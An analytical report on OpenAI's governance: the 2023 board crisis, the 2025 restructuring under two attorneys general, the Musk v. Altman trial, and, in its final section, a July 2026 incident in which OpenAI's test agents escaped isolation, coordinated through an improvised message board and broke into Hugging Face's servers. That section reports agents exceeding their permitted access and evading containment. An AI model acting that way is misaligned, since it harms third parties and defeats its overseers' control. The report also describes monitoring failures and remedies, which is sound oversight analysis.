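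There is also a good case that the directors mishandled a lawful decision. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. It found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected staff not to feel strongly either way.

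Sutskever's memo was also weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The memo alleged that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but Murati had heard this from a colleague, and Sutskever never asked that colleague about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several others named in the memo, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

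The directors had some reason to keep their plan secret before the dismissal, since they thought Altman would use any warning to stop them. That no longer applied once they had announced the dismissal, but PBS reported that they still refused to give specific reasons for it. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them and called the affair "amateur city".

The board also failed to secure Murati's public support. She privately supported its decision while discussing Altman's possible return with him. She later testified that he had been "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Had she explained her concerns to staff that Friday, fewer of them might have signed the letter.

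Sutskever's signature is the best reason to doubt that a clearer explanation would have been enough. He had written the case against Altman and thought dismissal was the right response, yet within three days he was asking for Altman's return. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. More facts about Altman's conduct would not have removed that threat.

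The directors' mistakes probably made the staff revolt faster and closer to unanimous. A better-prepared board might have kept enough staff to survive it. But OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft could still have hired anyone who left.

### Whether safety was the reason

Some early reports attributed the dismissal to a dispute over safety. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit the harm it might do. Others speculated that a technical advance had frightened the board, but Toner rejected that theory in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said the board dismissed Altman because he had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. As an example, she said the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

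According to the summary, WilmerHale similarly concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The firm found that the board's original statement had described its reasons accurately, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The review's obvious weakness is that Taylor and Summers commissioned and oversaw it after joining the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too removed from the investigation to assess it.

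Sworn testimony in 2026 nevertheless supports the review on the main point. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," California Insider reported.

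But some of the complaints about Altman's honesty involved safety. In a section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague thought the model GPT-4 Turbo had to go before an internal safety board. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, their paid expert on nonprofits and a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that if this was true, no board should have tolerated it, even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley said doubts about the nonprofit's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

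The evidence therefore counts strongly against the claim that the directors acted to stop a dangerous model. The dismissal is still relevant to safety, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive's account of safety reviews cannot oversee safety. The accusation about GPT-4 Turbo remains unproven. Sutskever admitted that he had known of it only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims as too late, so it did not resolve the accusation either.

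## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions set by two attorneys general

After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI had a new board but the same capped-profit structure. Investors then pressed the company to change that structure. OpenAI did not settle on a new one until October 2025, and two state attorneys general negotiated many of its terms.

### The first proposal and its opponents

OpenAI published its first restructuring plan on December 27, 2024. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the time of the plan, large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors on this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Investors had already put $6.6 billion into OpenAI that would turn into debt without a new structure. According to The Fletcher School, they wanted shares with uncapped profits and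 possibly seats on the board.

Under the plan, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC, valued by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit might have become very rich, but it would have had no more say over a dangerous model than any other minority stockholder.

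Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, objected almost immediately to "red flags" in the plan, which did not explain who would hold the voting rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that having a well-funded nonprofit alongside it would make it easier for the PBC to become a "normal company".

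In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to stop the restructuring and have the nonprofit's assets valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. They compared the case to those of nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. OpenAI's lawyers replied that those cases relied on laws that did not apply here, such as a California statute on health facilities.

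Eight days after the petition, the Not For Private Gain coalition sent its open letter to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general. The coalition urged them to ask why safeguards Altman had presented to Congress as important in 2023 had become "obstacles to its mission in 2024". Former employees called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" in a court filing that supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

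### Why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control

On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the decision came after "hearing from civic leaders" and talks with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice more directly credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

The two accounts agree, although the company had an interest in looking responsive and the officials in looking effective. The attorneys general also had leverage that nobody else had. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan got out, and had hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine it. Given the terms of the $6.6 billion, a lawsuit by either official could have been expensive even if it only delayed the plan.

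OpenAI's leaders may also have agreed to keep the nonprofit in control to protect the company from a takeover. Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025. As Not For Private Gain noted, the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could help fend off a hostile bid. This motive doesn't explain the safety terms, which offer no protection against a buyer.

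Those terms came later. In a second letter, on May 12, Not For Private Gain warned that "control" alone might mean little. Directors the nonprofit appointed would still have a PBC director's ordinary duty to balance the mission against stockholders' interests. If the nonprofit dismissed them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might make the same choice. The old for-profit arm had avoided this problem because its operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. The coalition asked for equivalent wording in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss both directors and executives.

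Three days later OpenAI's lawyers assured Bonta that the nonprofit could remove directors "at any time, for any reason", but they still described those directors' duty as balancing three interests. They also said the charities' allegation that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control was "just not true". But the charities had described the December plan fairly, and OpenAI had changed it only after they filed their petition.

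The position on safety had changed by September, when Taylor (2025) promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the mission would always guide safety decisions. The October deal went further by barring OpenAI from considering any other interest in those decisions. The attorneys general therefore probably won this term, the most important one, between May and October. OpenAI says it made "several changes as a result of those discussions".

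Investors also got the end of the profit cap, which they had asked for. Altman had announced the change in May, writing that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Neither attorney general restored it. California also had something to lose if the talks failed. Six recitals in its agreement concern OpenAI's ties to the state and the jobs, taxes and other benefits it brings. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority for safety.

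### What the agreements require

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents have largely the same terms. OpenAI renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and its business OpenAI Group PBC.

The Foundation and the PBC must have the same mission, which was already in the nonprofit's certificate. OpenAI had planned in December 2024 to give the PBC "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) nonetheless says OpenAI had not committed to this, and so treats the requirement as a gain over that first proposal. The attorneys general turned a stated intention into an obligation, and the PBC now needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission.

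The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove directors too, though stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation, which holds 26% of the stock, voted against removal, the other stockholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares. That percentage would fall if new share issues diluted the Foundation's stake. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares.

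On "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board oversees how all of OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or stop a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

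The committee's chair may not be a director of the PBC, but may observe all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get. The chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least one more director who did not serve on the PBC's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano filled that seat in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

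Other terms give the public and the attorneys general more information. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's attorney general quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense.

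The memorandum gives the attorney general notice of a change and time to examine it, but no power to forbid it, so stopping a change would require going to court. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing.

### A risky but lucrative model

Suppose OpenAI Group finishes a model that could earn several billion dollars a year. Tests put its risk just below the level at which company policy would block a release, but some researchers believe it would help criminals break into hospital networks.

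Management wants to launch, and the PBC's board must decide whether to allow it. Since hacking is plainly a security issue, the directors may consider only the mission. Unlike directors of an ordinary PBC, they cannot argue that waiting would lose stockholders billions. They can still argue that the revenue would pay for safer systems, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument in their letter to Bonta, warning that the company could not ensure beneficial AGI if it failed to keep up with better-funded competitors. A director who thinks the mission needs money can therefore still vote to launch, even though the rule excludes stockholders' gain as a reason.

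The SSC can stop the launch even though the model is below the company's thresholds. Its members act for the Foundation in that role and owe no duties to stockholders. But only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, are not on the PBC's board. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, said he would serve on the SSC, so every member apart from him and Kolter must also be a PBC director. Such a member could review the launch and the business's forecasts as a PBC director, and then be expected to disregard those forecasts when the SSC met.

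If the PBC released the model in defiance of the committee, the Foundation could sue to enforce its contract or replace the PBC's directors. But nine of the eleven people making that choice also sit on the PBC's board.

OpenAI defends the overlap in *Our structure*, saying that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 misjudged how staff would react, and people who also sit on the business's board should know the business better. But that familiarity also makes them less likely to resist management, and the agreements rely on training to keep their two roles separate.

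Even a director who serves only the Foundation has reason to consider OpenAI's share price, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might be better off with caution.

If the Safety and Security Committee allows the model's release, the attorneys general could argue that its members breached their duty to the mission. But the attorneys general might learn of the decision only afterwards, because California's memorandum requires notice of material changes to the committee's authority, not of its decisions. They would also have to show that members put commercial interests ahead of the mission, which is harder than showing that members misjudged a risk.

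The result could be different if the danger were less obviously a matter of security, for example if the model were of no use to hackers but so agreeable that lonely people spent whole days talking to it. Neither agreement fully defines "safety and security". Under California's wording, the phrase includes everything SSC members decide in that capacity, so the committee could arguably bring the problem under the mission-only rule by taking it up. But management might treat it as a product design question and never refer it to the committee. The PBC's directors would then weigh users' welfare against revenue, and Delaware law would protect almost any informed and disinterested choice. A separate clause on risks to "teens and others" requires OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce them.

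OpenAI has not released documents that might settle where the boundary is, including a September 2024 board resolution that sets out the SSC's powers and the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

### What the nonprofit gave up and received

The table adapts Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first proposal and the final deal.

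| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | Only a minority stockholder's vote | Appoints and removes directors; can block on safety |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Cap not mentioned | No cap |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |
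| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, or $130 billion, plus the warrant |

The nonprofit's largest financial loss was its right to everything above the cap. Whether the Foundation's 26% share makes up for that loss depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Under the 2023 terms that witnesses described at the Musk trial, the nonprofit would have received about $6 billion of the first $275 billion paid out, and everything after that. A plain 26% share is worth more than this if total payouts stay below roughly $363 billion, and less if they exceed it. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $731 billion under the old terms, compared with $260 billion from a 26% share.

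This arithmetic makes the old terms look better than they were. Microsoft's limit would have risen each year, reaching about $570 billion in ten years, and OpenAI had since taken money from other investors. The nonprofit might have waited decades for its share, whereas its stock is valuable now. The cap would have helped the public most if AGI arrived soon and made a few investors extremely rich. It was meant for that outcome, in which a 26% stake is a poor substitute.

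The attorneys general may have improved the Foundation's share. In January 2025 press reports valued its stake at about $30 billion, and in September OpenAI promised it more than $100 billion. Some of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, which the final deal put at about $500 billion. But the nonprofit's percentage also grew, because the earlier share of 9% to 19% would have been worth only $45 billion to $95 billion at that valuation. Fair financial treatment of the nonprofit had been one of Jennings's three aims. Microsoft received about 27%, slightly more than the Foundation, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%.

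The Foundation's stake has grown since. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started that year with about $14 million on hand. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but has not published a timetable. It gave away about $41 million in 2025.

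The nonprofit also lost its claim on AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded it, so OpenAI could have kept AGI off the market if that was best for humanity. Under the new deal, Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the Foundation has only its general powers over directors and safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

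The mission no longer comes first in decisions outside safety and security. Not For Private Gain gives the example of a PBC director deciding whether OpenAI should lobby against a law that would cost it money. The director may now weigh that cost against the public's interest, unless the decision counts as a safety decision.

### Verdicts on the deal

OpenAI calls its new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The claim has some basis, since neither Anthropic nor Google has a controlling charity that an attorney general supervises. But OpenAI's old structure also had such a charity, and it had more power. Jennings defended the deal after what she called "a long and intensive negotiation", saying that it requires "primacy for safety and security" and lets OpenAI keep innovating.

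Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen thinks the Foundation's control is "illusory" because nothing shows that the nonprofit has ever made the business follow its values (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the nonprofit's board did dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, although it backed down four days later, which supports Weissman's conclusion. Kolter's 2026 testimony that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed also counts against Weissman's reasoning. *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, argues that it was "never realistic" to expect the mission to come before profit when the nonprofit and the business had nearly identical boards.

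Not For Private Gain's judgment is more mixed and more persuasive. The coalition concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission" but was a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Campaigners and officials had preserved a veto over safety that OpenAI had been ready to give up, but not the nonprofit's authority over the rest of the business. They probably could not have preserved that authority while OpenAI raised money on the terms investors wanted.

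The coalition also thought that the attorneys general might in practice supervise OpenAI more closely than before, even though their authority had narrowed. They now have regular meetings and a list of specific promises, and anyone can see whether OpenAI has published a report or appointed a director by the deadline.

OpenAI reportedly plans a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner, which could change some of these arrangements. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will remain in force afterwards. The Foundation would have to approve any weakening of its own rights and give California 21 days' notice, but most of the directors voting would also sit on the board of the company going public.

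## Musk v. Altman and the limits of private lawsuits

While the attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI, Elon Musk tried to enforce its mission in court. Musk co-founded OpenAI, was one of its largest early donors and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, six months after the restructuring closed. It ended on May 18, when the court dismissed his claims because he had sued too late, without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its mission.

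### What Musk had to prove

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A person can create such a trust by giving property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use the property for that purpose. Musk had to show that his gifts created a trust with definite terms, that the defendants broke those terms, and that he sued in time.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, with the last payment in September 2020, according to the January 2026 ruling that let the case go to trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw). The total included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. In the ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained that a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for something specific, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said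 he gave on the conditions that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury that the money came without conditions, so Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

In March 2025 the judge refused Musk's request to halt the restructuring, but she indicated in her order that she would be inclined to block it if his donations had created a trust (Fortune, 2025). She called the emails Musk relied on "highly suggestive" and the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

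Musk's best evidence of bad faith was Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" and Brockman sent a similar assurance. In November, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

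The notes suggest that Brockman told Musk one thing and considered another, but they don't show that Musk's earlier gifts had conditions. Musk was also less attached to the nonprofit form than he implied in his lawsuit. He had proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla" "as its cash cow". OpenAI argued that it never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk supported a for-profit arm but left when his co-founders would not give him control. "We didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person," Altman testified, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

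The second claim was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires giving it back. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. An expert he hired traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to unwind the for-profit company.

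Those last two requests would have badly damaged a competitor of xAI, the AI company Musk had launched in 2023, which joined him as a plaintiff in the wider case. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (Time, 2026). Musk's motive is a good reason to be wary of the remedies he wanted, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke a promise.

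### The verdict

Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. He sued in August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if its period started before August 2021.

OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, after Microsoft gained an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model, Musk posted that this "does seem like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. That post makes it hard to believe he suspected nothing until later.

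Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he could not have known how much until Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. He had a point about what OpenAI disclosed. In 2019 the nonprofit moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and all its employees, to the for-profit arm. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the details of the profit cap. Altman had instead told him that investors understood they "should never expect a profit", although they could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got a share of what remained.

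The judge twice declined to settle the dates herself and left them to the jury. The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18 and reached a unanimous verdict in under two hours. They answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Both concerned timing, as Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. Because they found both claims too late, the jurors had to skip the questions on whether anyone had broken a trust and whether Microsoft had helped. They also skipped OpenAI's defences that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed it and that his own misconduct should bar him from relief.

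The jury's role was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion. She adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims.

Both sides then exaggerated what the jury had decided. Savitt told reporters that it had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts", the Daily Journal reported. The jurors did reject Musk's account of when he should have known, which is more than a procedural detail, but they made no finding on how OpenAI had treated its mission. According to The Decoder (2026), Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, though no judge or jury has found that they did.

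Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal, because the date on which he should have known he had a claim is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On May 26 his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). xAI's July appeal is in a separate suit over trade secrets.

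### Who else could have sued

In October 2025, OpenAI had tried to win judgment without a trial by challenging Musk's standing. OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no right to enforce a charitable trust even if one existed, because donors generally lack that right and Musk had not given the money to OpenAI directly. Some of it went through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI until it obtained its tax exemption. The rest went through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money and take the donor's advice on where to send it.

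Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. California courts follow the Restatement, a standard reference work on trust law. Its older edition did not include the person who created a trust among those who could sue, but the 2012 text does. She also held that the intermediaries made no difference because they had passed the money on as Musk advised, and that ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. OpenAI objected that California's list of permitted plaintiffs did not apply to it because it is a Delaware corporation. She disagreed because OpenAI has its main office in California and built up its charitable assets there.

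This part of the ruling helps only a few other donors. A donor must still prove that the gift had a specific purpose, and most people who give to a charity support its general work. OpenAI is unlikely to gain many more donors who could prove this, because it has raised money mainly from investors since 2019. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it.

Courts deliberately limit who can sue over a charity's mission. In *Holt*, the 1964 case that let people other than the attorney general sue in California, the court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by members of the public. If every ChatGPT user could sue over OpenAI's mission, OpenAI would spend much of its charitable money on lawyers.

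For OpenAI, however, the remaining plaintiffs are unlikely to act. Most of the nonprofit's directors, who can sue, also run the business they would be suing over, and the attorneys general had already agreed to the restructuring. OpenAI (2026) reminded the court in April that Musk had asked for the earlier injunction partly because the company had not received "proper approvals" from the two attorneys general. He lost that argument when they decided not to object in October 2025.

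### Time limits and gradual change

A deadline for suing makes sense because witnesses forget and other people make decisions assuming that an arrangement will stand. By 2026 Microsoft, other investors and staff owned nearly three quarters of OpenAI's business, and many of them had paid or worked for their shares long after the events of 2019. Unwinding the company would have hurt them over a promise they had no part in making.

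But a deadline for suing works poorly when a company drifts from its mission gradually. If a donor had sued in 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit arm, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in control and that the mission still came before investors' returns. A judge would probably have seen little harm to correct. A donor who waited until 2023 could have argued harm more easily, but OpenAI could have replied, as it did to Musk, that the donor had known about the new structure for years.

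The time limit for suing starts when a donor notices an early warning sign, or when the donor should have noticed it. Close attention can therefore work against a donor, and ignoring the signs doesn't help. A donor who wants to preserve the claim may have to sue over the first doubtful step, before knowing whether it will lead to anything more serious. This is an expensive way to supervise a charity, and it rewards a company that announces changes early but omits the details that make them important.

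Later steps may still lead to new claims. The October 2025 restructuring came after Musk sued, and the verdict does not address whether it was lawful. California's agreement with OpenAI partly avoids the problem, because a missed deadline has a definite date.

### What the lawsuit brought to light

In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, so Musk obtained information that OpenAI had no duty to publish. Some of it concerned Altman's 2023 dismissal, and Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes Musk's lawyer Steven Molo telling jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". The defendants still won, because the verdict depended on dates that were mostly recorded in writing.

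The documents show that in 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that donors had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". They also show that in February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft whose objectives included removing the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI publicly proposed much the same thing in December 2024. Its leaders had therefore considered ending the nonprofit's control before ChatGPT existed, and before investors made their 2024 money conditional on a new structure.

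OpenAI's main defense against the charge of looting a charity is the wealth the charity now holds. Its lawyers repeatedly cited the value of the nonprofit's stake, roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Molo compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's defense is strong in financial terms, since donations would never have produced such a sum. It does not address Musk's complaint that OpenAI had stopped being open, or the question of who controls its technology.

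The case also revealed how much OpenAI's leaders stand to gain personally. Brockman testified that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on evidence from the case to list interests in companies that do business with OpenAI:

- Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after its agreement with California.
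- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

The campaign site calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", a stronger claim than its evidence supports. OpenAI needs chips and electricity, and these may have been good deals. The site does not report whether Altman, D'Angelo and Taylor stayed out of the decisions or whether OpenAI considered other suppliers. But the board should check whether OpenAI keeps the Charter's promise about conflicts of interest, and three of its members have such conflicts.

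According to the same site, the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. These officials do not need a donor's standing, and Musk's delay does not prevent them from acting. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so it could require OpenAI to fully disclose the conflicts of interest without considering whether they harmed the mission.

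## OpenAI's safety committee and the 2026 Hugging Face attack

Under the restructuring agreements of October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was the hardest test yet of the committee's oversight. Four months later, California's attorney general, who had negotiated the agreements, sued OpenAI over the attack, but not for breaching its mission.

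### The committee's record before the attack

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, described its work when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Besides the two formal requests to delay a model, he recalled many times when a model had to wait because the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain called this encouraging, but added that the public knows little about when or why the committee used its powers.

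Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC has real influence. Without dates for the committee's requests, it is unclear whether OpenAI's agreements with the states contributed to that influence. The committee was set up in 2024 and may have made its requests before the agreements were signed. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for short delays.

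The delays Kolter described also came shortly before a model's release, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using agents with fewer safeguards than its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. They were mostly looking for solutions to their test problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems.

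OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

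On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and within days OpenAI restarted the hacking tests. The agents soon regained internet access and attacked Hugging Face over the following weekend.

At least two groups of staff had therefore seen signs of trouble before the crash. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The company did not name who approved the restart. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, which suggests the old rules were vague.

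OpenAI was also using software elsewhere to scan models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. In August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

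### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, can use tools during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In November, OpenAI let four outside organisations begin assessing both its models and its monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

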